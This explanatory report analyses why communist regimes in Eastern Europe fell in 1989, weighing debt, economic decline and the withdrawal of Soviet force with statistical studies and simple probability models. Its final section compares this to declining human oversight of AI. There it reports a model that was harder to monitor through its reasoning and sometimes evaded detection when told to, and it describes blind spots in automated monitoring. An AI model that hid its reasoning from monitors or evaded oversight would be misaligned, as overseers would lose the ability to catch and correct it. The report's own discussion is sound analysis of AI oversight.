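The government could have provided some relief. In the mid-1980s debt service had averaged about $2 billion a year, enough to increase hard-currency imports, which were below $5 billion, by roughly 40%. The CIA's *Romania's Draconian Economic Policies*, a brief dated 18 November 1989, noted that the regime could now move resources to the domestic economy fairly quickly if it needed to calm unrest. The CIA did not expect this. It thought the next five-year plan would give priority to industry, exports and building foreign exchange reserves.

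The hardship therefore continued after the debt was repaid, partly because Ceaușescu chose to prolong it. Some of the damage would have lasted anyway, because the country could not replace worn-out power stations and drilling equipment within a few months. While Romania owed money, the government could blame foreign bankers for the cold flats. Repayment may have removed that excuse after March 1989, leaving only the government's own policies to blame. Ban concludes that the regime had by then exhausted its economic sources of legitimacy, and that this contributed to its fall even though Romania had no organised civil society.

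Romania is therefore a poor example of a country that fell without a debt problem. It had no debt in 1989, but the way it had repaid its earlier debt had left its people cold and hungry. The case does refute the idea that communist governments fell only because they depended on lenders. Ceaușescu had no lenders to please and ordered his forces to shoot, but the army changed sides after protests in Timișoara and Bucharest. Milanović calls the outcome a coup, which would give more weight to the officers and officials who abandoned Ceaușescu than to the hardship of the crowds. Ban treats it as a popular uprising. Neither description explains why the government fell in December 1989 and not in the much harder winter of 1984–85.

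### Economic crises and dictatorships in larger samples

Statistical studies of many dictatorships avoid the problem of having only nine cases, but they disagree about whether economic crises are linked to the breakdown of autocracies. In *Authoritarian Regimes and Financial Crises*, Pavlova (2021) finds earlier research almost evenly divided on the question.

Scholars disagree partly because they ask different questions. *Democracy and Development* (2000), by Przeworski and his co-authors, studied 141 countries between 1950 and 1990. It found that a country's income did little to predict when a dictatorship would give way to democracy, but strongly predicted whether a democracy would survive. This finding concerns income levels and reveals little about the effects of crises. Gasiorowski's *Economic Crisis and Political Regime Change* (1995) examined crises in developing countries from the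 1950s to the 1980s. It found that recessions made democracies more likely to break down but had no effect on transitions to democracy. High inflation made such transitions less likely until the early 1970s and may have made them more likely in the late 1980s. The inflation result is a weak basis for judging Eastern Europe, because the effect may have reversed within twenty years and the region was not in the sample.

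Economic and political trouble can each cause the other, so a correlation between them is hard to interpret. For example, investors may withdraw their money because they expect a government to fall. In *Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?*, Burke and Leigh (2010) therefore used weather and commodity prices to isolate changes in growth that politics cannot have caused, covering 154 countries from 1963 to 2007. They found that faster growth made a move towards democracy less likely in the short run, and that contractions caused by bad weather particularly influenced when such moves happened.

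*Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Brückner and Ciccone 2011) uses rainfall in sub-Saharan Africa to estimate how income shocks affect democratic transitions. A temporary 1% fall in income raised the probability of a transition by 1.3 percentage points. If the effect is proportional, a 5% fall would raise it by 6.5 points, and most governments would still survive. Both studies give good evidence that a sudden economic shock can bring down a dictatorship. But droughts are brief and people do not usually blame their government for them, so the results may not apply to a 15-year slowdown in a country whose government claims to run the whole economy.

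Geddes's work suggests that single-party regimes should be harder to bring down than other dictatorships. In the 1999 article that linked downturns to regime transitions, she found that military regimes lasted about 9 years on average and single-party regimes about 23. Soldiers can return to their barracks and keep their careers, but party officials usually lose their positions when the party loses power, so rival factions have good reason to stay united in a crisis. Her single-party average excludes regimes that foreign troops kept in power, which include most of the Eastern bloc. East European parties may have been as united as any others and still have needed Soviet troops to stay in power.

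### Debt crises and autocratic survival

Pavlova's own study is the most relevant to debt. Her main sample covers 2,851 country-years of autocratic rule between 1960 and 2011, with 181 currency crises, 67 banking crises and 93 sovereign debt crises, in which a government missed payments or restructured its debt on worse terms for its creditors. She used probit regressions, which estimate how each factor changes the probability of an event, and controlled for growth, income, oil, type of regime and other differences. She related political change to conditions in the previous year to reduce the risk of mistaking effects for causes.

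Most autocracies survived their financial crises. In a sample of 113 countries, only 18% of crises coincided with the collapse of a regime. Regimes also fall in normal times, so that figure alone does not show whether crises made collapse more likely. The data allow a rough comparison with years without a crisis. They include 709 country-years of financial crisis and 75 cases in which a crisis coincided with a change of leader or regime. If each case fell in a different country-year, such changes occurred in 10.6% of crisis years, compared with 10.3% of years without a crisis.

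The results change when crises are separated by type. Only sovereign debt crises had a statistically significant link to democratic transitions, and they had no clear effect on the removal of leaders unless a banking crisis occurred at about the same time. The coefficient for that combination was 0.35, which would raise a 10% yearly risk of losing office to nearly 18%. Eastern Europe could hardly have had a banking crisis of this kind, since the state owned the banks and decided whether they could fail.

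Pavlova also finds that debt crises were more dangerous for autocracies that held competitive elections, while non-competitive elections seem to have helped regimes survive. Poland partly fits this pattern, because its government survived eight years of rescheduling and then lost power within months of allowing Solidarity to compete for seats. But the government agreed to hold competitive elections partly in response to the economic crisis, so the crisis may have brought it down through the elections.

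A study based on missed payments cannot explain most of the events of 1989. Of the six East European governments that fell, only Poland's had been failing to pay its creditors on schedule throughout the previous year. Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria were paying, and Romania was finishing its repayments. Most of these five would count statistically as regimes that fell without a debt crisis, yet Hungary had imposed years of restraint to avoid one, and Romania had imposed much harsher austerity. Pavlova lists Ceaușescu's overthrow among the prominent breakdowns that a financial crisis contributed to, but a model that covers only the previous year would probably not show the connection.

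Models based on yearly data also understate the danger of slow decline, as Pavlova points out. In these models, an 8% fall in one year looks more dangerous than 4% falls in each of five years, although the longer recession reduces output by more than 18%. Economic decline in the Eastern bloc was mostly slow, so these models might show little effect even if long stagnation had seriously weakened the regimes.

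In *Political economy and the ghosts of the past*, a comparison of Spain and Romania, Ban and Tamames (2015) argue that economic shocks create opportunities for regime insiders, opposition leaders and mass movements but do not determine whether anyone uses them. This interpretation fits most of the results above.

### Events that were not independent

The East European cases of 1989 were not independent of one another, although statistical tests usually assume that cases are. All six governments lost the prospect of Soviet intervention at about the same time, and events in one country changed what people elsewhere dared to do. Hungary's open border led to the East German exodus, and Czechs and Slovaks saw the Berlin Wall open eight days before their own mass protests began. The debts were also connected, because Poland's missed payments had made banks wary of its neighbours.

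Treating the six collapses as independent makes patterns in the table look more convincing than they are. All six regimes that fell belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, and none of the three survivors did. If membership had nothing to do with survival, this exact division would occur by chance once in 84 tries, which would normally be strong evidence that membership mattered. But if the six collapses were one event, there are only four independent cases, and the same pattern would occur by chance one time in four.

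The truth lies somewhere between six separate events and one. A standard formula estimates how many independent cases a group of related ones is worth:

effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

*n* is the number of cases, and *ρ* measures how closely their outcomes move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always match. For six countries, the formula gives 1.7 cases if *ρ* is 0.5 and 1.2 if it is 0.8. Nobody knows the right value for 1989, but any plausible one leaves too few cases to separate the effects of debt, slow growth, Soviet policy and the example of neighbouring countries.

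The comparison also depends on which countries are included. Albania had left the Warsaw Pact in 1968, and its 1976 constitution banned foreign loans, but its communists gave up their monopoly in December 1990 and lost power in 1992. Romania had stayed in the pact but kept its distance from Moscow, and no Soviet troops had been stationed there since 1958, so the loss of Soviet protection cannot have weakened Ceaușescu as it did the Czechoslovak leaders. Yugoslavia was outside the pact and deeply in debt. In 1981 it received what Milanović describes as the largest loan the IMF had ever made, yet it never escaped its debts. He argues that the economic disaster of the 1980s opened the way for the nationalism that destroyed the country. If Albania, Yugoslavia and Vietnam are added to the original nine countries, five of the eight indebted regimes fell, compared with three of the four that owed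 little or nothing.

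## Whether the economic conditions made collapse likely or only affected its timing

Debt alone did not determine whether a communist government fell, since some heavily indebted ones survived and some without debts fell. Debt and slow growth may still have made collapse more likely. The claims that collapse was likely and that nobody could have predicted 1989 can both be true, though writers often treat them as incompatible.

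### A likely collapse with an unpredictable date

Suppose that every year brings a 20% chance of a serious shock, such as a wave of strikes, a loss of credit or a failed harvest. A sturdy regime falls in 5% of these shocks and a fragile one in 50%. The yearly risk of collapse is the chance of a shock multiplied by the chance that it is fatal, and

risk over ten years = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)¹⁰

| | Sturdy regime | Fragile regime |
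|---|---|---|
| Share of shocks that are fatal | 5% | 50% |
| Risk in any one year | 1% | 10% |
| Risk over ten years | about 10% | about 65% |

These numbers are illustrative. The fragile regime will probably fall within the decade, but someone who predicts each January that it will survive the year will be right nine times out of ten. If economic decline made sturdy regimes fragile, it made collapse likely, and the shocks determined when it happened.

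The example also shows that "likely" means little without a time limit, since even the sturdy regime has an 87% chance of falling within 200 years. Over a long enough period, every cause of collapse affects only its timing, so it is more useful to ask whether economic decline made collapse likely within ten or twenty years.

Some of the real shocks were as random as the example assumes. Grieveson and colleagues compared harvests with temperature records and found that the springs and summers of 1972 and 1975 were nearly 1.5°C warmer than the long-term average. Grain production in those years was 13–27% below the average for the 1970s and 1980s. In their regressions, national income grew faster when grain output per person did. Economic decline partly caused other shocks, because a government with no money for subsidies has to raise food prices, which can set off strikes. Decline could therefore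 raise the risk of collapse by making shocks both more frequent and more dangerous.

### Economic weakness with and without Soviet force

As long as people expect Soviet troops to rescue their government, a weak economy may do it little harm. In the table, the yearly chance of a shock is still 20%, and the shares of shocks that bring down the government are invented. The ten-year risks are calculated from these figures.

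| | People expect Soviet force | People do not expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy economy | 2% of shocks fatal, ten-year risk 4% | 10% fatal, risk 18% |
| Weak economy | 4% fatal, risk 8% | 60% fatal, risk 72% |

The risk rises by 68 percentage points from the safest case to the most dangerous one. If the economy weakens first, its weakness adds 4 points and the loss of protection adds 64. If protection goes first, its loss adds 14 points and the weak economy adds 54. Each factor's effect depends on whether the other is already present, and neither order is the correct one for dividing the increase between them, so even perfect data could not show which cause mattered more.

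In the example, a healthy economy alone would have cut the risk of collapse in 1989 from 72% to 18%, and continued Soviet protection alone would have cut it to 8%. Evidence that Gorbachev's restraint was essential therefore does not show that the economy was unimportant.

*Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy* (Harrison 2002) presents a formal model with a similar interaction. A dictator pays to monitor workers, rewards them for effort and threatens to punish them if they slack. The threat costs him almost nothing as long as everyone believes it. If workers strike anyway, he must decide whether punishing them is worth the expense.

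Suppose that he loses 18 units by punishing a strike, and that he values a unit received next year at 0.9 of a unit today. A gain of 1 unit every year from next year onwards is worth 9 units to him now. He will punish the strike only if the system brings him more than 2 units a year after he has paid for monitoring and rewards. If it brings him 1, he may still be willing to run it, but he will not punish the strike to defend it. Once workers stop fearing punishment, they also want more pay for the same effort, which reduces his gain further.

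In Harrison's account, the cost of monitoring the Soviet economy rose for decades, until the system depended on a reputation for never giving way that it had inherited from Stalin. Gorbachev weakened that reputation, and when workers tested it by striking in summer 1989, the government rewarded them instead of punishing them. Soviet output began to fall the next year. This sequence fits Harrison's model, but he has no measurements of the monitoring costs it depends on.

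His model concerns Soviet workers and their own government, but Moscow's reputation may have protected its allies in much the same way. On 10 December 1981, three days before martial law in Poland, KGB head Yuri Andropov told the Soviet Politburo that it should not send in troops even if Solidarity took power. Poles did not know this, so if Andropov meant it, fear of an invasion protected the Polish government for several years after Moscow was no longer willing to invade.

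### The horse, the jockey and the racetrack

The economist Joseph Berliner sorted explanations of the collapse by comparing it to a lost horse race, a metaphor that Grieveson and colleagues adopt. The race may have been lost because of the horse (the command system), the jockey (the policy makers) or the track (the world economy).

János Kornai blamed the economic system rather than its leaders. He thought that a system without private owners or a profit motive was unsustainable in the long run, but he did not say how long it could last.

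In *The Soviet Collapse*, Yegor Gaidar, who was acting prime minister of Russia after the Soviet Union broke up, blames both the Soviet economic system and outside events. He starts with Stalin's seizure of the peasants' farms, which ruined agriculture. State grain purchases stayed at about 65 million tonnes a year from the 1960s to the late 1980s, while the urban population grew by 80 million. The country had to import grain, and it paid with oil because hardly anyone in the West wanted its machinery. In September 1985 Saudi Arabia stopped restraining its output to support the oil price, which Gaidar estimates cost the Soviet Union about $20 billion a year.

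By Gaidar's account, the Soviet government had three ways to close the gap: demand hard currency from its allies for oil, slash food imports or cut the arms industry. It found all of them politically impossible and borrowed instead. In 1989 it tried to assemble 300 banks for a large loan, but only five would take part. Western governments were the remaining lenders, and Gaidar says they would have refused to lend if Soviet troops had crushed Solidarity.

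The $20 billion estimate looks too high. Western countries imported 85 million tonnes of oil and oil products from the bloc in 1986, according to a study that Grieveson and colleagues quote, and the price had fallen by about $14 a barrel. The loss on those imports comes to roughly $9 billion. Cheaper gas and a weaker dollar made the real loss larger, but probably did not double it.

Gaidar's evidence about Western credit also comes mostly from after 1989. His most dramatic quotation, in which the head of the state planning committee warns of "a veritable collapse", is from a meeting about oil deliveries for 1991. His example of Western governments threatening to withhold money concerns the Soviet crackdown in the Baltic republics in January 1991. Both are good evidence about the end of the Soviet Union, but they do not show why Soviet troops did not intervene when Poland changed governments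 in the summer of 1989.

A reviewer in City Journal reads Gaidar as saying that Soviet failure was preordained for purely economic reasons, and objects that he dismisses everything else. Yet according to Grieveson and colleagues, Gaidar also wrote that higher oil prices or cheaper loans could have saved the Soviet Union. If so, the system alone did not make collapse inevitable. Barnes (2011), in *Do We Have a Winner?*, was struck by how widely scholars had come to accept the oil explanation, since oil had played only a small part in most earlier studies of the Soviet breakdown.

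The economist Vladimir Kontorovich (1993), in *Economic fallacy*, rejected the view that the economy had doomed the Soviet system. He thought the economy was viable, but that slow growth, military spending and foreign pressure tempted an overconfident Gorbachev to reorganise it. Harrison quotes him attributing the collapse to "a small number of disastrous decisions by a few individuals".

The order of events in the Soviet Union supports him. The 1987 law on enterprises, in force from 1988, let factories keep their profits. Grieveson and colleagues, drawing on the historian Vladislav Zubok, report that factories spent the money on wages instead of equipment and often replaced cheap goods with expensive ones. New cooperatives bought from state firms at fixed prices and resold at market prices. By Harrison's figures, average public-sector pay rose by 2.9% in 1985 and 9.4% in 1989, and the budget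 deficit grew from 4.6% to 18.6% of spending. Output per person was still rising slightly in 1989, but real incomes then fell by a third in four years.

Harrison objects that blaming individuals does not explain why a few mistakes could do so much damage, or why nobody reversed them. Kontorovich must also explain why the reforms began. *Fall of the Soviet Economy* (Patterson 2001) reviews a book that Kontorovich edited with Michael Ellman. One of the book's two main questions is why perestroika, Gorbachev's restructuring programme, began when it did. If slow growth was part of the answer, economic decline contributed to the collapse even though the economy was viable.

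According to an article from the Hoover Institution, the Soviet economic system, the Soviet Union and the bloc ended in separate events on different dates. The steep fall in Soviet output came after the revolutions in Eastern Europe, so it cannot have caused them. Kontorovich's argument matters for Poland or Czechoslovakia mainly because the leader who unsettled the Soviet economy also withdrew Soviet protection.

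Grieveson and colleagues blame all three parts of Berliner's scheme, but they base their conclusion that these economies "might have survived" on the jockey, meaning policymakers' decisions. The decisions they blame include the heavy borrowing, the new oil pricing rule of 1975, Gorbachev's reforms, the Soviet Union's waste of its oil windfall between 1973 and 1985, and the repeated devaluations in Hungary, Poland, Romania and Yugoslavia. They estimate that a 1% devaluation was associated with a 0.8% rise in prices.

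Some items on their list are hard to reconcile. They count as mistakes both low investment before 1970 and the loans that governments took out to make up for it, but a government that avoided both would have had to hold down consumption or defence spending. They also say that the 1975 oil rule triggered or at least catalysed the collapse. Elsewhere, however, they find that worsening terms of trade hurt Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia most and other members much less, and they conclude that the end of communism "cannot be blamed on this factor". The crisis of 1989 began in Poland and Hungary, not in the two countries hit hardest. They admit that they have not decisively explained the timing.

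The economist Timur Kuran argued that people under a dictatorship hide what they think, and that each will protest openly only after enough others have done so. In a group of ten workers, for example, one might protest whatever happens, another once one person is protesting, another once two are, and so on, until all ten are in the street. If the worker who needed one companion needs two instead, the first protester stays alone. The two groups are almost equally discontented, and the workers may not know how many protesters the others are waiting for. Economic decline may make many people readier to protest, but even a good estimate of their average readiness would not be enough to predict when a revolution will happen.

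Kuran's argument is compatible with any of the others because it explains why the timing of the collapse surprised everyone but leaves open how likely the collapse was. Like Kotkin's bank-run analogy, it fits East Germany better than Poland, where millions of people had openly joined Solidarity.

### Changing one thing at a time

These arguments imply different answers about what would have happened under other conditions. The entries below are inferences from each argument, not its author's predictions.

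| | No borrowing in the 1970s | Dear oil after 1985 | A Soviet leader willing to use force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kornai | Decline continues, perhaps sooner | Collapse comes later | Collapse comes later |
| Gaidar | Little change for the Soviet Union | Collapse comes later, perhaps much later | Regimes last until grain and credit run out |
| Kontorovich | Little change | Little change if the reforms go ahead | Survival, if he also leaves the economy alone |
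| Grieveson and colleagues | Better chance of survival | Better chance, unless Moscow wastes the money | Outside their economic argument |
| Kuran | A different date, still unforeseeable | A different date, still unforeseeable | People go on hiding their views |

Judging what would have happened without the loans of the 1970s means holding the planning system, world prices and Soviet policy constant. Czechoslovakia, which borrowed little, is the closest real case. Its government fell anyway, but only after Poland, Hungary and East Germany had changed, so its fall does not show what would have happened if Poland had also avoided debt. Poland without debt would still have had costly food subsidies, and its workers had rioted over prices in 1970, when it owed very little. It would also have had less Western machinery and grain. But it would not have had to cut imports in the 1980s, and its government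 would have needed Solidarity's help less. Avoiding the loans would probably have made the events of 1989 less likely in Poland and, mainly through Poland's example, elsewhere.

High oil prices after 1985 would have helped Moscow most. With Gorbachev, his reforms and the allies' debts unchanged, the Soviet Union could have bought its grain without having to seek credit. East Germany would have earned more from the oil products it sold in the West. Poland, which relied on coal, would have gained little, and its strikes of 1988 would probably still have taken place.

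High oil revenue did not reliably make Moscow willing to intervene. Andropov argued against invading Poland when oil was near its peak price. The fall in the price did not start Gorbachev's reforms either, because he launched his anti-alcohol campaign in May 1985, four months before the Saudi decision to raise output. Expensive oil might have made him more cautious in 1987 and 1988, when he took much bigger risks with the economy. It could plausibly have prolonged the Soviet Union by years, but there is much less reason to think it would have saved the Polish government.

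A Soviet leader willing to use force would probably not have relaxed censorship at home or urged reform on his allies, so the effect of force is harder to isolate. If such a leader had faced the same debts and slow growth, the best evidence for what would have happened is from 1953, 1956 and 1968, when Soviet troops restored control within days or weeks. Force would very likely have kept most of the six governments in power beyond 1989. Romania is the likely exception, because Ceaușescu did not depend on Soviet troops.

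Force would have solved none of the economic problems and would have cut off the bloc's remaining Western credit. Gaidar argues that even if the men who tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991 had found a division willing to shoot, it could not have supplied the cities with grain. The longer a leader who relied on force stayed in power, the more often he might have needed his troops, and the more the weak economy would have mattered.

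Of the three changes, continued Soviet force would have been the most likely to prevent the collapse in 1989. Its withdrawal was therefore close to a necessary condition in most of the six countries, but this does not show that governments with healthy economies would have fallen without Soviet force behind them.

### Ten years of decline without collapse

Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Collapse of Communism in the East Bloc* states that structural weaknesses had "in some ways, made revolt inevitable". It also reports that Polish communists expected the 1989 agreement to keep them in power for four years and that Hungary's communists expected to win free elections. If they had judged their chances better, they might not have accepted the agreement or the elections, so at least the peaceful form of the revolt depended on their mistakes.

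Few people predicted the collapse. According to The New York Review of Books, Kuran searched for people who had and found only the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik, who expected it to follow a war with China between 1975 and 1980. According to The Moscow Times, the Soviet economist Grigory Khanin predicted in the early 1980s that national income would shrink by 20% by 1990. In the figures Harrison uses, income per person peaked in 1989 and then fell by more than Khanin had predicted. Khanin correctly foresaw the danger but predicted it too early, as one would expect of a good forecaster assessing a fragile regime.

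Someone who expected collapse in 1979 should have become less confident by 1988. Suppose that this person thought the regime equally likely to be sturdy or fragile, as in the first example. A sturdy regime survives ten years with a probability of 90% and a fragile one with a probability of 35%. After ten years without collapse, the probability that the regime is fragile is therefore

0.35 / (0.35 + 0.90) = 28%

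A quiet year is equally likely under a fragile regime and a strong one, so only shocks are evidence of how a regime would cope with a crisis. If the observer knows that the regime has survived exactly two serious shocks, the probability that it is fragile falls to 22%. Poland's survival of the strikes of 1980, martial law and the loss of credit was therefore better evidence of strength than Bulgaria's quieter decade.

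Survival is much weaker evidence about the economy when a regime has Soviet protection. In the second example, while people expect Soviet force, a regime with a weak economy has a 92% chance of surviving ten years, and one with a healthy economy has a 96% chance. An observer who started with even odds that the economy was weak would still put the chance at 49% after seeing the regime survive. Survival under Soviet protection was good evidence that the protection worked, but very little evidence about what would happen without it. It was therefore a mistake to take the quiet of the early 1980s as proof of stability, or the sudden fall of 1989 as proof that collapse had been close throughout the decade.

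Testing each position fairly also requires knowing what would have counted against it. Gaidar's argument would be weaker if records showed that Soviet leaders in mid-1989 ruled out force without considering Western credit. Gorbachev's private talk with Krenz that November, in which he rejected bloodshed without mentioning money, is a small piece of such evidence. A planned economy that kept pace with Western innovation for decades while bailing out its firms would have refuted Kornai. His claim about sustainability is much harder to test because he set no date, so North Korea could survive for another thirty years without proving him wrong.

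Soviet output did not fall deeply before the main reforms, as it would have had to for the output record to count against Kontorovich's argument. A government that fell after avoiding the mistakes listed by Grieveson and colleagues is harder to explain under their account. Czechoslovakia partly fits that description, because it avoided heavy borrowing and is not among their cases of exchange-rate mismanagement, but it could not avoid the Soviet mistakes.

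Kuran's position would be weaker if someone with access to people's private opinions had been able to predict roughly when they would act. Friedrich, the director of the Leipzig youth institute, came close in 1988, when he warned Krenz that the party had one to three years to become more open. He did not predict a revolution, but his warning suggests that the discontent was less hidden from the government than from the public.

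## Declining human oversight as a precondition for losing control of AI

A weak economy did little visible harm to communist governments while people expected Soviet troops to protect those governments. Human control over AI might also weaken without visible harm. Some companies now leave most of their programming to AI systems, and their staff cannot read everything those systems produce. The danger would be a decline in overseer capacity, the ability of the people and institutions in charge of a system to check, correct and stop it. If that capacity declined for years without a visible failure, people might lose control after a shock they could once have contained, such as an AI system acting outside its instructions.

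The comparison with the Eastern bloc is this report's own, but AI researchers have long discussed slow weakening and sudden failure. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) described a slow catastrophe, in which AI becomes ever better at pursuing whatever people can measure, and sudden breakdowns, in which systems that tend to expand their own influence come to dominate. He doubted that a single malicious system would seize power. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that even incremental progress could erode human influence over the systems that run society, without any hostile AI or single breakthrough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) comes closest to the idea of a precondition and a trigger. It describes small disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until a critical event causes a catastrophe.

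These are arguments about what could happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technical progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. That assumption needs defending, since a society in serious trouble might also stop improving its AI.

The available evidence is narrower than these scenarios and comes mostly from companies that write software or build AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) helps interpret it by distinguishing how much oversight a company can carry out, how much it does carry out, and how much it needs. The "oversight gap" is the amount needed minus the amount carried out. It can widen even while people check more than before, if the amount needed rises faster.

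### Checking that lags behind output

Hungarian factories raised their output in the 1980s while their machinery wore out, and the output figures alone did not show the wear. Code review partly serves the same purpose in a software company as maintenance does in a factory. A programmer submits a change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the product.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. They estimated AI's effect by comparing each developer's output before and after that person began using it, with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months as a control.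 Output per developer roughly doubled after ten months. Their preferred estimate attributes an increase of about 46% to AI, and the rest includes company-wide changes.

Reviewers could not keep up:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of developers reviewing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
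| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying the shares by the volume suggests that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many, while the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. This company's reviewers fell behind even though they did more work, unlike in Hungary, where the stock of equipment itself shrank.

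The company did not undo a larger share of its changes, and developers did not fix AI-written changes unusually often, so automated review may have been good enough. But He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and how hard the code is to maintain, so there may be harm that these figures do not show. AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, so reviewers did not simply approve them without scrutiny. The company-wide decline in human review is a single trend at an unusually enthusiastic company, so it cannot show how much AI caused the decline or how common such declines are.

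Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has a similar problem outside programming. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August its interactive AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks with little help) worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so they build tools to keep track of the agents instead.

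Junior jobs have also become a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring, which resembles the bloc's falling investment more closely than the review backlog does. If people learn to judge code by first writing it, a company that trains fewer beginners now will have fewer experienced reviewers later. This loss is plausible, but Wilmers and colleagues do not report that it has happened. Anthropic's hiring managers put more weight on judgment than they used to, which might partly offset it.

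### Dependence on work done by AI

Poland's factories had come to depend on Western parts. A company that reorganises itself around AI might likewise find it expensive to stop using AI, even when it has good reason to.

Anthropic's reliance on its own model, Claude, has grown quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September the company published an index of the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", meaning Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction, but it was not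 fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as chat messages, and there is no standard method for comparing such an index across companies. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work. The increase would still be steep even if the 26% figure were far off, provided Anthropic measured both months the same way.

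The cost of withdrawal depends on how much more people produce with AI than without it. If this ratio is *u*, then

share of output lost by stopping = 1 − 1/*u*

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Taken literally, that would mean a loss of 88%, but the company says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain because it counts lines of code, not their value. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output, which would mean a loss of 75%. The company thinks this estimate was also somewhat too high. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, infers from the code figures that researchers' output more than doubled. That would mean a loss of over half, though some of his colleagues disagree with his reasoning.

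Debt is an imperfect comparison for this dependence. Poland's debt kept growing after the new loans stopped, whereas a company that gives up AI owes nothing and could in principle return to its earlier pace. Its accumulated code is the closest equivalent to debt. An engineer who merges code at eight times the old rate adds two years' worth in three months, and someone has to maintain all of it. Anthropic quotes one employee who had not personally written code for about five months, and another who described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop working on systems directly may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors.

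Competition may also discourage AI developers from pulling back, much as lenders limited Hungary's choices. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a company pausing alone would mainly change who was ahead.

Yet one developer recently paused some of its work, to its own disadvantage. In August 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that a significant number of workloads involving its new Astra models remained paused until it could move them to more secure computing environments, because it had decided that the models might have a critical level of cyber capability. It gave safety and alignment work priority in the move.

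The pause is good evidence that OpenAI can still stop some of its work despite its dependence on AI. Gierek's government could not have left its factories idle for months while it looked for safer suppliers. But OpenAI knew about the danger and chose which work to interrupt. Doing all its research without AI, or dealing with a problem its monitoring had missed, would be much harder. The company's dependence is also growing. By September, OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

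### Reports that overseers cannot easily check

In 1989, East Germany's leaders based decisions on a debt figure that their own banks had helped inflate. People who oversee AI also depend on reports they cannot fully check, including some that AI systems produce about themselves.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. Companies scan this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, says that this monitoring works less well on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary text, and most of the worrying results came from tests in which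 it was asked to evade detection.

Several OpenAI researchers, including the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had anticipated this risk. Gizmodo notes that they co-wrote a 2025 paper in which they described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile". According to Fortune (2026), some safety experts worry less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting designs that make a model's reasoning even harder to read. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

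OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices:

flags = cases of misbehaviour × chance of detection

Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor flagged 80 of those cases. Astra's 40 flags could then mean that it misbehaved 50 times and was flagged at the same rate, or that it misbehaved 100 times and was flagged at half the rate. The first explanation is more likely, because Astra also did better in OpenAI's other alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what people intend. OpenAI also monitors what its models do, not only what they write. Still, a falling number of flags is less reassuring as reasoning becomes harder to monitor, and OpenAI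 concludes that it needs ways to check models beyond reading their chains of thought.

At Anthropic, most monitoring is automatic too. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Business Today gives the flagged share as one or two per thousand, so people received roughly one transcript in every one or two million this way. Employees also see what agents do during their own work.

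In one sense this is closer supervision than human programmers ever had, since no employer checks their every action before they take it. But if both monitors overlook the same kind of misbehaviour, it will not be among the 50 cases. To find it, people would have to read random transcripts. If the problem occurred in one transcript in 10,000, they would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 50 a week, this would take more than eleven years.

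METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Its criticisms included the size and framing of a staff survey. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took into account changes METR expected Anthropic to make, kept the criticism of the survey.

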